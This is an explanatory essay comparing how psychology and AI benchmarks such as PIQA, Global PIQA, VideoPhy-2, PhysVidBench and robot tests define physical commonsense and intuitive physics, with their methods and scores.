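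Supporters have had more success answering the complaint that the models covered only rigid blocks. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the approach to liquids and points to preliminary evidence that it also works for sand. Other researchers have changed the physics engine. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* attributes the uncertainty to people's idea of gravity, whereas Battaglia and colleagues had attributed it to how people see the blocks and to possible pushes.

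In July 2026, Ullman wrote that there was still no strong consensus on whether people rely on simulation or heuristics. Several recent accounts combine the two and suggest that the mind switches between them depending on the problem. This seems the most plausible view, given that people are good at judging towers and also know about eels. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that such a resource exists, but adds that it could consist of simulation or general rules.

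### Testing without words

Babies can't give ratings, so developmental psychologists measure how long they look. Violation-of-expectation tests rely on the fact that babies look longer at things they didn't expect. In a 2011 experiment, twelve-month-olds watched objects bounce around in a container with holes in it. A screen then hid the inside, and after a delay one object came out. The babies looked longer when that object was less likely to come out, given how many of each kind there were and how far they had been from the holes. Davis and Marcus call the match between looking times and a model's probabilities "astonishingly precise", though they note that the model has the objects move at random, unlike real bouncing balls.

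Researchers have adapted the method for AI systems that watch videos. The system predicts what comes next, and the researchers treat the size of its prediction error as its surprise. They show it two closely matched events, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and reappears and a ball that does the same but vanishes. The system passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible event. Guessing gets 50%. The test doesn't require language.

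*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), by Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, tested five ideas this way, including that objects persist when hidden and that solid things don't pass through each other. Their system, PLATO, represents a scene as a set of separate objects. It showed the expected surprise for all five ideas, even after the equivalent of 28 hours of video. Similar systems without separate objects did much worse. The researchers took this as support for the view in child psychology that thinking in terms of objects comes first.

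*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) concludes, by contrast, that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Meta's V-JEPA model learned from ordinary videos by predicting an abstract summary of missing parts rather than their pixels. On the IntPhys benchmark, its predictions were less accurate for the impossible video than for the possible one 98% of the time. Models that predict pixels were close to chance, as were models that watch videos and answer in words. But V-JEPA scored only 62% and 66% on two other sets of videos, so its success depended a lot on the test videos.

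*IntPhys 2* (2025), by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, uses the same method with more complicated computer-generated scenes. People were nearly perfect, while most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored about 50%. Newer models may do better. In 2026 Ullman still considered it unclear how closely video-generating models match human cognition.

A system that passes such a test has learned that objects don't vanish, but the test doesn't show how the system makes its predictions. Nobody built a physics engine into V-JEPA. Ullman lists Piloto and colleagues' deep-learning approach among the alternatives to mental simulation.

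### How the benchmarks use the term

In an appendix, Chang and Arnett call their definition of physical commonsense "much broader than 'intuitive physics'". They describe intuitive physics as using mental simulations to predict how objects will behave in an environment. For this they cite Battaglia and colleagues, Piloto and colleagues, and the 2017 paper on game engines.

This wording makes simulation part of the definition, so a person who knows without simulating that the shaken box still holds its contents would not be using intuitive physics. That settles by definition a question psychologists have debated for years, and it puts Piloto and colleagues' work under a label that doesn't clearly fit it. It is better to define intuitive physics by what people can do and treat simulation as one theory of how they do it.

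"Broader" also wrongly suggests that physical commonsense includes all of intuitive physics. The two overlap, but each includes things the other doesn't. For example, judging which way a tower will fall is part of intuitive physics, but nobody would call an error of ten degrees a gap in common sense.

Chang and Arnett dropped generic questions that seemed too easy, such as whether heating water makes it hot or cold, but kept questions about local customs. Selecting for difficulty makes sense for a benchmark, but it had the slightly odd effect of removing some of the clearest cases of physical commonsense and keeping some of the least clear.

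Bisk and colleagues don't separate the two ideas. They use "robust intuitive-physics model" in the caption of their first figure, but the short description published with the dataset calls PIQA a benchmark for "naive physics reasoning". These phrases come from different traditions. Naive physics recalls Hayes's plan to write everyday knowledge out in logic, while an intuitive-physics model, at least since Battaglia and colleagues, suggests something like a simulator. Bisk and colleagues probably just wanted a word for physics without equations. But a reader who takes the caption literally will expect PIQA to show whether a system can predict what happens in a scene, and multiple-choice questions about household tips are poor evidence of that.

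Psychologists also blur the line between physical commonsense and intuitive physics. Battaglia and colleagues present their intuitive physics engine as an explanation of common-sense reasoning. One of their examples is that stacking dishes near the edge of a table is a worse idea when children are running about, which a person can know without looking at any particular dishes.

### Does the answer depend on this scene?

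One way to separate physical commonsense from intuitive physics is to check whether the answer depends on the exact starting conditions of a particular scene. If moving something by a centimetre could change the answer, the question is about intuitive physics. A physical commonsense question has the same answer for any ordinary object of the kind it asks about.

The table applies this to one of Battaglia and colleagues' towers, two PIQA questions and a problem from a 1999 study that Davis and Marcus describe.

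| Question | Would a small change to the scene matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will this tower of ten blocks fall? | Yes, since some towers only just stand | Intuitive physics |
| Should someone make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a trash bag or a tin can? | No, since trash bags inflate and tin cans don't | Physical commonsense |
| Should someone lift an egg yolk by squeezing a bottle and letting go, or by pushing and not stopping? | No, since any soft plastic bottle springs back | Physical commonsense |
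| A narrow glass and a wide one are equally tall and contain water to the same height. Which must tip further before it pours? | No, since it is always the narrow one | Physical commonsense |

The test works well for the tower and the pillow. It also gives a sensible result for the egg question, although Bisk and colleagues chose that question to illustrate an intuitive-physics model. Choosing between the two written methods takes only general knowledge about soft bottles. Lifting the yolk without breaking it would depend on how hard the person squeezes and how close the bottle is, so doing the task in a kitchen could test intuitive physics.

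The test starts to fail with the glasses. When a glass tips, the water rises towards the rim on one side, and it rises faster in a wide glass because the rim is further from the middle. If the water starts 4 cm below the rim, a glass 8 cm wide pours at 45 degrees and a glass 4 cm wide at about 63. This pattern holds for all straight-sided glasses with enough water in them, so the test counts it as general knowledge. But hardly anyone knows it. Of the 20 people in the study who answered without picturing the glasses, 19 got it wrong, and those who imagined tipping them did much better. People apparently had to simulate a particular scene to work out a general fact.

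So the test sorts questions regardless of how people answer them. A person can answer a general question by mental simulation, and someone who has seen the same tower fall ten times can answer a question about it from memory.

The criterion works less well for violation-of-expectation tests, which measure surprise in babies and video models. A ball that rolls behind a screen doesn't vanish, whatever the ball's speed or the screen's height, so the criterion counts these tests as physical commonsense, while nearly everyone who works on them calls them intuitive physics. It seems fairer to say that some of the most basic facts about objects belong to both categories than that the researchers have the wrong name. The difference from PIQA seems to be that these tests show the event, while PIQA describes it.

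There is also no exact point at which a change stops being small. The description of PIQA includes the example that an apple can go on top of a book but a book can't go on top of an apple. That is right for most purposes, but a patient person could probably balance a light paperback on a flat-bottomed apple. Likewise, a tower with its top half hanging far over the edge will fall whatever the exact positions of the blocks, so some questions about particular towers have answers that hold for any similar tower.

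Even so, the test explains why written benchmarks contain so little intuitive physics in the psychologists' sense. To ask in words whether one of Battaglia and colleagues' towers will fall, a question writer would have to give the positions of all ten blocks to within a fraction of a block's width. A system could then answer with geometry, while a person would probably have to draw the tower first.

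## How video and robot benchmarks define the term

Benchmarks that use video can include questions about particular scenes, such as a tower of ten blocks, and benchmarks that use robots can also check whether a system completes a task. Many of their makers use the term "physical commonsense", as Bisk and colleagues did for PIQA, but they list different abilities under it. One of the best-known video benchmarks could give full marks to events that would be wrong answers in PIQA.

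### NVIDIA's sixteen abilities

The longest list comes from *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), a paper by the chip maker NVIDIA about two models that answer questions about videos. It defines physical common sense as a general understanding of the environment, one that doesn't depend on having a particular kind of body and that supports predictions about what is plausible. The researchers think people acquire it "primarily through passive observation", and they mention what infants understand within a few months of birth. Bisk and colleagues, by contrast, wanted systems to learn by interacting with the world.

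| Category | What a system has to work out (NVIDIA's name for it) |
|---|---|
| Space | Where things are in relation to each other (relationship), whether an arrangement is possible (plausibility), how someone can interact with an object (affordance), and what the surroundings are (environment) |
| Time | What someone is doing (actions), what comes first (order), what caused what (causality), how the viewpoint changes (camera), and what to do next (planning) |
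| Fundamental physics | An object's properties (attributes), its condition, such as raw or cooked (states), what stays the same about it, even out of sight (object permanence), motion and balance (mechanics), light, electricity and magnets (electromagnetism), heat (thermodynamics), and impossible events (anti-physics) |

Attributes, affordance, relationship and order correspond closely to the parts of Chang and Arnett's definition. Some of the others make sense only for video. "Camera" means working out where the camera is and how it moves, which everyday tasks such as washing up don't require. "Anti-physics" means recognising situations that defy the laws of physics, such as objects suddenly disappearing or time running backward. People don't encounter these in daily life, but a system that watches edited or computer-generated video does. "Electromagnetism", despite its technical name, includes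 shadows and reflections, which everyone knows from daily life.

The affordance subcategory covers how objects interact with people, animals or robots, so it includes the agents that most written benchmarks leave out. NVIDIA's second list, for "embodied reasoning", has a test of whether a person or robot can carry out a given action in the scene, so affordances count towards two different scores.

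The paper is also unclear about what counts as intuitive physics. In one place it treats the 16 subcategories as a taxonomy of intuitive physics, but it also has a separate intuitive physics test with three tasks of 100 videos each. A model has to tell whether a video is running forward or backward, reassemble a shuffled picture, and detect whether an object vanished while it was hidden from view. Object permanence therefore counts as both common sense and intuitive physics, and the picture puzzle is closer to a jigsaw than to anything Battaglia and colleagues studied. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 77% on the puzzle, where chance is 25%, but only 50% and 48% on the other two tasks, where chance is 50%.

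For the common sense test, the NVIDIA team collected 5,737 questions about internet clips and chose 604 of them by hand, covering 426 clips. Of these questions, 336 have two possible answers, such as yes and no, and 268 have more. Only the final answer counts, so a model can reason badly and still get the point. The test has 298 questions about time, 226 about physics and 80 about space. NVIDIA gives the three categories equal weight in its averages, so a question about space counts nearly four times as much as one about time. On this average, GPT-4o scored 55.6% and NVIDIA's larger model scored 60.2%.

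### The same questions in PAI-Bench

*PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has three parts, and the one on understanding video reuses NVIDIA's list. That part's numbers of initial questions (5,737) and final questions (604) and its split between categories also match NVIDIA's, so it is almost certainly the same test. *PAI-Bench* adds a human score of 93.6%, compared with 38.9% for guessing. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 with a moderate amount of reasoning, scored 71.4%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

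Even with identical questions, the scores in the two papers aren't quite comparable, because PAI-Bench's averages, unlike NVIDIA's, count every question equally. Alibaba's largest Qwen3-VL model scores 64.9% by PAI-Bench's method, but the same answers would score 62.5% by NVIDIA's.

Models that received the questions without any video did no better than guessing. The researchers take this as proof that the test is unbiased, since a model can't get by on what it has read. In PIQA, by contrast, the written question contains everything a reader needs. Scores on the video test depend heavily on how well a system sees, so one that knew every fact in PIQA could still fail because it didn't notice which object moved first.

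Another part of PAI-Bench tests models that generate videos, and there common sense and physics are two separate domains out of six. An AI judge watches each generated video and answers questions about what should be in it. Google's Veo 3 scored 93.0% on common sense. The judge was the same Qwen3-VL model that got 64.9% on the understanding test. That low score is less worrying because the judge gave real videos 96.6%, so the questions about generated videos must be much easier. The paper's "common sense" scores of 93% and 65% therefore come from very different tests.

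### PIQA items turned into videos

PhysVidBench started from PIQA itself, so it shows most clearly how the meaning changes when the same material moves to video. Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVidBench*, built it to test text-to-video models, which produce a short video from a written description called a prompt. They worked as follows:

1. They took the right solutions from more than 17,000 PIQA questions with published answers.
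2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selected solutions that use a tool for a secondary purpose or an object in an unobvious way, such as scraping ice with a credit card.
3. The same model rewrote these as short descriptions of actions that a camera could show. After checks by hand, 383 prompts remained, about 2% of the original pairs.
4. Each prompt also got a more detailed version that spells out the physical effects.
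5. The researchers derived yes/no questions from the detailed versions, such as whether a required event happens. There are 4,123 of them, about 11 per prompt, and the right answer is always yes.

To score a video, one model writes eight captions for it, and another answers the questions using only the captions. The video passes a question if the answer is yes based on at least one caption.

PhysVidBench does not use PIQA's wrong solutions. In PIQA, the question about the egg yolk is whether to release the squeezed bottle or keep pushing. PhysVidBench's prompt describes the whole event, in which hands squeeze the bottle, place it over the yolk and release it, sucking the yolk into the bottle. The video model is therefore given the answer to the PIQA question and only has to show the event. PIQA tests whether a system can choose a method that works, while PhysVidBench tests whether it can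 depict one, and a system might be able to do either without the other.

The questions fall under seven dimensions: fundamental physics, object properties and affordances, spatial reasoning, temporal dynamics, action and procedure, changes in materials, and force and motion. These are much broader than the definition Bisk and colleagues gave for the same items. They also overlap so much that the average prompt belongs to about six of the seven, so the scores for different dimensions are partly based on the same videos.

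The best of 12 models passed 36.2% of the questions on average. Guessing would not give 50%, because a video has to show the event. Pairing one model's videos with questions written for other prompts lowered the share of yes answers from about 34% to 4%. The highest score was 40.9% on object properties and affordances and 23.7% on temporal dynamics. RoBERTa's trouble with "before" and "after" in PIQA looks similar, but captions may also record timing less well than they record objects. The models, which include OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, belong to an earlier generation.

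### Videos that obey physical law

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng et al., 2025) also tests text-to-video models, but it uses physical commonsense to mean that a video follows the laws of physics as people intuitively understand them. Three people rate each video's physical commonsense from 1 to 5 without seeing the prompt. Raters separately judge whether the video matches the prompt. The main score is the share of videos that get at least 4 on both scales.

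VideoPhy-2 has no goals, so a video of a foolish plan loses no marks for physics as long as the plan fails realistically. If a video shows someone pressing a bottle against an egg yolk and pushing until the yolk breaks realistically, it deserves a 5 for physical commonsense, and also a 5 for matching the prompt if the prompt described this. A realistic video of someone failing to put on eyeshadow with a toothpick deserves the same scores under the same conditions. Both methods are wrong answers in PIQA, where the wrong solutions are mostly things a person could do that wouldn't achieve the goal.

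Benchmarks also differ in the subjects they choose. Bansal and colleagues started with over 600 actions from existing video collections and dropped those that involve little motion, such as typing, chewing and applying cream. Of the 197 actions they kept, 143 are sports and other physical activities, such as tennis and pole vaulting, and 54 are interactions with objects. A language model then wrote 20 prompts for each action.

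The best model, Alibaba's Wan2.1-14B, scored 32.6%, and Sora scored 23.3% on only 60 videos. A harder subset consists of the 60 actions on which another model, CogVideoX-5B, never succeeded. CogVideoX-5B's score on that subset was therefore bound to be zero, so Wan2.1's 21.9% is more useful.

The raters found that the videos most often broke rules tied to the conservation of mass and momentum, in about 40% of cases, and broke rules about reflection and buoyancy less than 20% of the time. In one Wan2.1 video, a rock rolls uphill and speeds up. People can see that this is wrong without physics lessons, so although the rules are described as laws, many of the judgements are close to those infants show when they look longer at an impossible event.

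Researchers still use VideoPhy-2, but not always with human raters. *PhysOPSD* (2026), which proposes a way to make generated videos more plausible, reports scores based on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores are hard to compare with the 2025 results because raters can differ in how strict they are.

Bansal and colleagues had trained an automatic rater whose physics ratings correlated with people's at 0.37 on new prompts. Sanli and colleagues tested it on their own videos, where its correlations with people's answers ranged from −0.18 to 0.23, depending on which model had made the videos. They present this as a weakness of the rater, and it probably is one, but the two groups also measured different things. For example, a video in which a bottle stands next to an egg and nothing happens breaks no physical law, but it fails nearly every question about lifting the yolk.

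### Robots that have to act

A robot must be able to grasp a hot pan by its handle as well as know that the handle is there. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies controlled a simulated robot arm in simulated homes. The table shows the eight tasks and the highest success rate any policy achieved on each.

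| Category | Task | Best policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reasoning | Pick up an object surrounded by clutter | 18.0 |
| Physical reasoning | Pick up an object with other things on top of it | 14.0 |
| Physical reasoning | Pick up an object inside a container such as a drawer | 0.0 |
| Physical reasoning | Pack objects surrounded by clutter | 12.1 |
| Physical reasoning | Pack objects with other things on top of them | 14.2 |
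| Affordances | Pick up an object by the right part | 26.6 |
| Affordances | Stack blocks, with larger ones below smaller ones | 0.2 |
| Object permanence | Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0.3 |

A planning program with full information about the scenes succeeded every time, because the researchers kept only scenes that it could solve. Its success shows that the tasks are possible, but not how well a person with the same arm and cameras would do.

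Guru and colleagues use "physical reasoning" narrowly, to mean acting on objects that are hidden behind, under or inside other things. They take these three situations from research on infants. They mention intuitive physics as another category of commonsense that they may add later.

The affordance tasks come closer to Gibson's idea than most written tests, because success depends on what the robot's particular gripper can do. In one task, the robot is told to pick up a hot pan and succeeds only if it lifts the pan by the handle. When the researchers dropped the handle requirement, success rates roughly doubled, so the policies could often lift the pan but gripped the wrong part. Guru and colleagues conclude that the policies fail at reasoning about affordances. However, naming the handle in the instruction hardly helped, so the trouble may be in following instructions rather than in knowing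 that pans get hot.

Another instruction is to pick up a mug to give to someone. The right part to grip is again the handle, so that the robot doesn't touch the place where the person will drink. Either grip is physically possible, and the handle is preferred for hygiene or good manners, so the task includes a little social knowledge under the name of affordance.

In the object permanence task, two upside-down mugs drop onto a surface, and one of them covers a ball. None of the five policies has a memory, so none could choose the right mug except by luck. Guru and colleagues therefore built another system, in which a model with memory points to a mug and a second program grasps it. This system succeeded 28.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the program tried to grasp a mug at random. Since a random choice is right half the time, the program must have lifted the mug it went for in about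 35% of attempts. The 28.2% then implies that the system pointed to the right mug about four times in five, so its low score came largely from failed grasps.

Guru and colleagues argue that tests of reasoning or action alone would not represent real robot work. That is a good reason to combine the two in a robot benchmark, but a low score on a combined test doesn't show a lack of commonsense. In the cluttered scenes, for example, success fell by more than half when at least five other objects surrounded the target, and policies increasingly went for the wrong object. A person who reached for the wrong thing in a crowded cupboard would seem careless or short-sighted rather than ignorant about objects.

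### Keeping the abilities apart

*VKnowU* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores to abilities that other benchmarks combine. Its 1,680 multiple-choice questions, most of them reworked from earlier collections, cover 1,249 videos. It divides what it calls visual knowledge into eight tasks. Four concern the physical world, and four concern people: what will happen next, what someone feels, what someone intends, and how people are related. The table shows the physical tasks and one of the social ones.

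| Task | Guessing (%) | People (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | 50.0 | 97.5 | 60.5 |
| Object affordance | 50.0 | 93.5 | 90.0 |
| Object material | 50.0 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Spatial awareness | 31.9 | 95.4 | 62.7 |
| Social relation | 25.0 | 89.2 | 85.0 |

Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 73.9% on the four physical tasks, but that average describes none of them well, since the model scored about 90% on affordances and on materials and less than 60% on each of the other two. Across models, scores on the physical tasks tended to rise and fall together, as did scores on the social tasks, which gives some support to separating the two groups. The low scores on intuitive physics may be partly due to the videos, because the researchers drew on IntPhys 2, a benchmark on which most models had already scored close to chance.

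The next table compares what each benchmark counts as physical commonsense. "Dynamics" means how things move or change in a particular scene, and "physical law" means that the benchmark uses the laws of physics as a category or as a standard for right answers.

| Benchmark | Properties | Affordances | Relations | Dynamics | Physical law | Social knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Yes | Yes | In some questions | Hardly | No | As background |
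| Global PIQA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No | In some questions |
| Cosmos-Reason1 and PAI-Bench (understanding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the goals of actions |
| PhysVidBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| VideoPhy-2 | Only when a video gets them wrong | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MolmoSpaces-CommonSense | Mainly size | Yes | Yes | Left for later | No | In handing over a mug |
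| VKnowU | Separate task | Separate task | Separate task | Separate task | Part of intuitive physics | Four separate tasks |

Some cells are matters of judgement. For example, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes PIQA as targeting affordances, the use of objects, and "intuitive physical constraints", which could be read as a kind of dynamics. But no column has a plain "yes" in every row. Affordances come closest, but VideoPhy-2 leaves them out.

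The survey *Generative Physical AI in Vision*, which lists inconsistent definitions among the main obstacles to evaluation, also covers other schemes. Two benchmarks for generated images and videos divide physical commonsense into mechanics, optics, heat and material properties. The first VideoPhy sorted its prompts by whether the interacting materials were solids or fluids. *PhysicsMind* (2026) uses "physical common sense" for questions about centres of mass, levers and Newton's first law, topics close to school physics.

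The term can mislead researchers who compare benchmarks. For *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) made realistic videos of colliding objects with exact records of the forces, and wrote questions about the videos. They compared 41 models' scores on these questions with the same models' averages on eight "common sense" benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 for questions about spatial layout but 0.36 for mechanics and 0.39 for materials. They concluded that current definitions of common sense are a poor guide to physical understanding.

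The eight benchmarks, however, include MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, and OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. Neither comes close to PIQA's definition of common sense. Some NewtPhys questions are about an object's density or stiffness, which most people couldn't estimate well from a video. Cavada and colleagues haven't yet tested people on these questions. The weak correlations show that scores on exam questions and text reading poorly predict a model's grasp of mechanics, but they are not evidence about what PIQA or Global PIQA measures.

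## The line with social and cultural knowledge

Handing someone a mug by its handle takes both physical and social knowledge. Such mixtures are common because children learn what objects are like and how people behave with them at the same time.

Two kinds of knowledge about people get mixed up with physical commonsense. Social commonsense is everyday knowledge of people's motives, feelings, reactions and norms, and most of it is supposed to hold for people in general. For example, someone who drops dinner on the floor will probably want to clean it up. Cultural knowledge covers foods, customs and norms that are familiar in one community but may be unknown in another, such as what families eat for dinner and whether they sit on the floor to eat it.

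### Questions about people

A year before PIQA, some of the same researchers published *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), a test of social commonsense with 37,588 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with three answers. They started from ATOMIC, a collection of statements about the causes and effects of some 24,000 short events. ATOMIC sorts these statements into nine types, none of which is about objects. Six concern the person who acts, including what they need, intend and feel, and three concern how other people react (*Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, 2022).

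Objects still matter in many of the questions. In one, Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small elevator, and it is awkward. The possible reasons given are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator, or to flirt. The right answer is to squeeze in. Sap and colleagues explain that there was no room, which is a fact about the size of elevators and bodies. In another question, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell a secret, and the right explanation is that Jordan wanted nobody else to hear. That makes sense only because a quiet voice doesn't carry far.

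Neither question would belong in PIQA, though, because the physical facts stay the same whichever answer the reader picks. The elevator is just as small whether or not Tracy was flirting, and the answers differ only in her motive. In PIQA's eyeshadow question, both answers assume that someone wants to colour an eyelid, and they differ in the tool. So a reasonable first test of what a question is about is to look at what differs between the answers and treat everything else as background.

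This test doesn't always give a clear result. In a third example, Alex has spilled food all over the floor and can taste it, mop it up or run around in it. A reader could reject the last option because wet food is slippery, or because adults don't do that.

People chose the right answer to 84% of a sample of SocialIQA's test questions. This figure isn't comparable to the 94.9% for people on PIQA, which comes from a majority vote among selected workers. The best model of 2019, a large version of BERT, scored 64.5%. It got 45.5% of the validation questions right when given only the answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the wording of the answers gave some clues to the correct one.

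Some answers also depend on where the reader lives. In one question, Alex beats the older and stronger Aubrey at arm wrestling, and the reader must choose whether Alex feels ashamed, boastful, or in need of more practice. "Boastful" is the only option that suits a winner, but in a community that expects the young to defer to their elders, a winner might well feel embarrassed. Sap and colleagues mention in a footnote that culture can influence how people reason about other minds, but they treat social commonsense as one thing and give it a single score.

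### What an object is for

*COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) extended ATOMIC to objects and sorted the result into physical and social knowledge. The resulting collection, ATOMIC 2020, has 1.33 million short statements, each linking two phrases by one of 23 relations, which fall into three groups. For example, the relation "is made of" links "bread" to "dough".

| Group | Relations | Statements | Example |
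|---|---|---|---|
| Physical-entity | 7 | 208,316 | Bread is made of dough |
| Event-centred | 7 | 199,140 | Being allergic to cats can stop someone from adopting one |
| Social-interaction | 9 | 923,657 | Someone who votes for another person wants to give support |

The groups are based on what a statement starts from, which doesn't always match the kind of knowledge it contains. The physical-entity group covers people as well as things, so it includes the statement that a baker wants quality ingredients, which is about a motive. Hwang and colleagues deliberately mixed physical and social knowledge in the event-centred group. They had online workers write down personal, situational and social obstacles to events. For adopting a cat, these included an allergy, a lack of pet shops nearby, and a landlord who forbids pets.

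The researchers also had workers rate a random sample of the statements. The workers judged most of the social statements they accepted to be "sometimes" true or "likely", while the physical ones were slightly more often "always" or "often" true. This fits the idea that objects are more predictable than people, but the evidence is weak because the raters agreed only moderately and the researchers had deliberately favoured knowledge that holds only in some circumstances.

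The relation for what an object is used for is the hardest to classify as physical or social knowledge. It accounts for 165,590 statements, about four fifths of the physical-entity group. Workers first listed the items people need for an event, such as a popcorn bucket for eating popcorn, and the items' expected uses. They then thought up creative but feasible uses for the same items, such as wearing the popcorn bucket as a hat, perhaps to a costume party.

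Raters accepted 82.3% of the object uses in ATOMIC 2020 and 96.3% of those in ConceptNet, an older collection with few unusual uses. Hwang and colleagues think ATOMIC 2020's creative uses caused the difference. They asked raters to judge whether a statement was true or likely, and some raters seem to have found hats made from popcorn buckets far-fetched, although a bucket would fit on a head.

What an object can do is different from what it is for. A bucket fits on a head if it is large enough, but whether it is for popcorn depends on what people do at the cinema. If everyone stopped eating popcorn, the bucket could still hold it but would be for something else. Similarly, ATOMIC 2020 links bread to making French toast. Bread soaks up egg everywhere, but only people who know the dish would give French toast as a use.

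A strict definition of physical commonsense can't exclude all customary uses, because knowing that a mug is for drinking is some of the most basic knowledge about objects. But it could exclude questions in which both answers would work and only custom makes one right. That would exclude a question about whether to eat noodles with a fork or chopsticks, but keep one about whether to eat them with a spoon or a colander.

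### How Global PIQA's questions came about

Workers on one website wrote and rated ATOMIC 2020 in English, so the customs in it are probably mostly American. Global PIQA, which has contributors in many countries, has done more than any other benchmark to bring customs into physical commonsense. 335 researchers built its first version, from October 2025, which covers 116 language varieties with 100 questions each.

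Chang and Arnett announced the project in late June 2025 and set a deadline of 15 September. They recruited contributors through mailing lists, online communities and personal contacts, and offered them co-authorship instead of payment. Each group had to submit at least 100 questions in PIQA's format, and a native speaker had to check them all. Most groups wrote their questions by hand. One group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends, and another read the questions aloud to parents and grandparents to see whether they sounded natural.

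The instructions mainly required that the right answer relate to the physical properties of one or more objects and that an average native speaker be likely to know it. But Chang and Arnett also encouraged questions about religion, literature, folklore and art, and it is hard to make the answer to a question about a folk tale depend on an object's physical properties.

Some groups combined physical and cultural knowledge. One began with an object from the local culture and then considered its physical properties. A Polish contributor worked from basic laws of physics and the properties of materials. Others moved far from physics. One group adapted questions from reasoning textbooks that people in India use to prepare for competitive exams. One Amharic set, half of which began as AI-generated questions, covered sports, culture, history, politics and education.

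The Sinhala set shows how loosely contributors could use the label "physical commonsense." *Sinhala Physical Common Sense Reasoning Dataset for Global PIQA* (2026) presents 110 questions, most of them about Sri Lanka. Chang and Arnett list the set's subjects as literature, religion, mythology, sports, food and history.

Unlike the other sets, the English set reuses questions from the original PIQA. Its contributors took about 100 good questions from PIQA's test set, preferring ones about American or British life, such as Thanksgiving, and corrected some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore scored its 97% in English on questions whose originals had been on the web for years.

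### Five rules for keeping or dropping questions

The groups submitted about 29,000 questions, and the organisers had to decide which ones fitted. They used five rules.

| Kind of question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Where places are, such as cities and famous monuments | Keep |
| Customs and social norms | Keep |
| Abstract logic puzzles | Drop |
| Trivially easy questions | Drop |
| Obscure history | Drop where possible |

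The first rule is the most surprising because it lets the location of a city count as commonsense in Global PIQA. ATOMIC 2020 excludes such knowledge. When Hwang and colleagues took material from ConceptNet for it, they removed facts such as Shenzhen being in China because they wanted knowledge that people gain from experience. The rule about obscure history has an exception, probably because every language needed 100 questions and some groups had hardly any extra.

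One author applied the rules by reading English translations made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and dropped about 2,000 questions, or 7%. This was practical for a collection in more than 100 languages, but when native speakers later reviewed the final selection, they changed nearly half of the translations, though most of the changes were small. They also edited 7.3% of the original questions and replaced 22 in the Malayalam set that made no sense. Chang and Arnett repeated the checks for the 18 languages where the translations had needed the most correction.

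They also marked each question as culturally specific or not. A question counts as culturally specific if it meets at least one of three conditions:

1. It has a word that doesn't translate well into English, such as the name of a dish.
2. It describes a particular holiday, tradition, story or saying.
3. Its right answer probably varies by region, as with traffic rules.

The first condition can rarely apply to a question written in English, so the label partly measures distance from English. Only 13% of the English questions have the label, compared with all of the Yoruba and Hindi ones. The label also describes what a question mentions, which may be unrelated to what a person must know to answer it. Chang and Arnett acknowledge that people can answer many of these questions without knowing the dish or tradition mentioned.

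The selection method raised the share of culturally specific questions further, because the organisers took those first when choosing 100 questions per language. Yoruba and Hindi had about 1,400 questions each, so they could easily fill the set with cultural ones, while a language with barely 100 kept whatever its contributors had written. In the 2026 version, 41% of all the questions are culturally specific, compared with 60% of those in the final selection.

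### Palm oil, akki rotti and water puppets

Of three Global PIQA questions that combine custom and physics in different ways, the Yoruba question about thinning palm oil is the most physical. Palm oil is partly solid at room temperature and, like butter, runs when warm. Water doesn't mix with it, and cold water would make it stiffer. Someone who has melted butter but never seen palm oil can work out the answer. The question meets a strict definition of physical commonsense, although every question in its set is labeled cultural.

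The Kannada set includes a question about akki rotti, a rice-flour flatbread from the Indian state of Karnataka. The dish's name alone makes a question about it culturally specific. But much of what a cook knows about akki rotti is knowledge of rice flour, which has no gluten, so the dough tears when stretched and has to be patted flat. A baker in Norway who works with rice flour would know this without having heard of the dish.

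The Vietnamese question about water puppets depends more on custom, because the makers could have chosen metal or lacquered leather instead of wood. A person can still answer it by ruling out paper, the only other option given. If the wrong answer had been another kind of wood, a person would have needed to know the tradition.

So the wrong answer can decide whether a question tests physical commonsense or social and cultural knowledge, even if the topic stays the same. In the table, the choices about palm oil and what puppets are made of come from Global PIQA, and the rest are made up.

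| Topic | A choice that physical knowledge settles | A choice that only custom settles |
|---|---|---|
| Palm oil | Thin it by heating it or by adding cold water | Use it red or pale in a certain stew |
| Akki rotti | Pat the dough flat or stretch it like pizza dough | Serve it with one chutney or another |
| Water puppets | Make them of wood or of paper | Open the show with one character or another |

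In October 2025, Chang and Arnett argued that customs may count as physical because everyday interaction is embodied, meaning that people carry it out with their bodies. The argument has some merit. Wearing a sari is a custom, but the person putting it on has to know how to fold and tuck the cloth so that it stays up. If it falls down, the mistake is physical. A community's customs include a lot of practical knowledge of this kind.

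The argument from embodiment covers too much, though. In many communities it is rude to pass food with the left hand, but the left hand can hold a plate as well as the right, so nothing about hands or plates explains the rule. If using the body were enough, Jordan's leaning over to tell a secret would also be physical commonsense, and so would most of SocialIQA. Embodiment is a good reason to count knowledge of how to carry out a custom, but not knowledge of when the custom applies or whom breaking it would offend.

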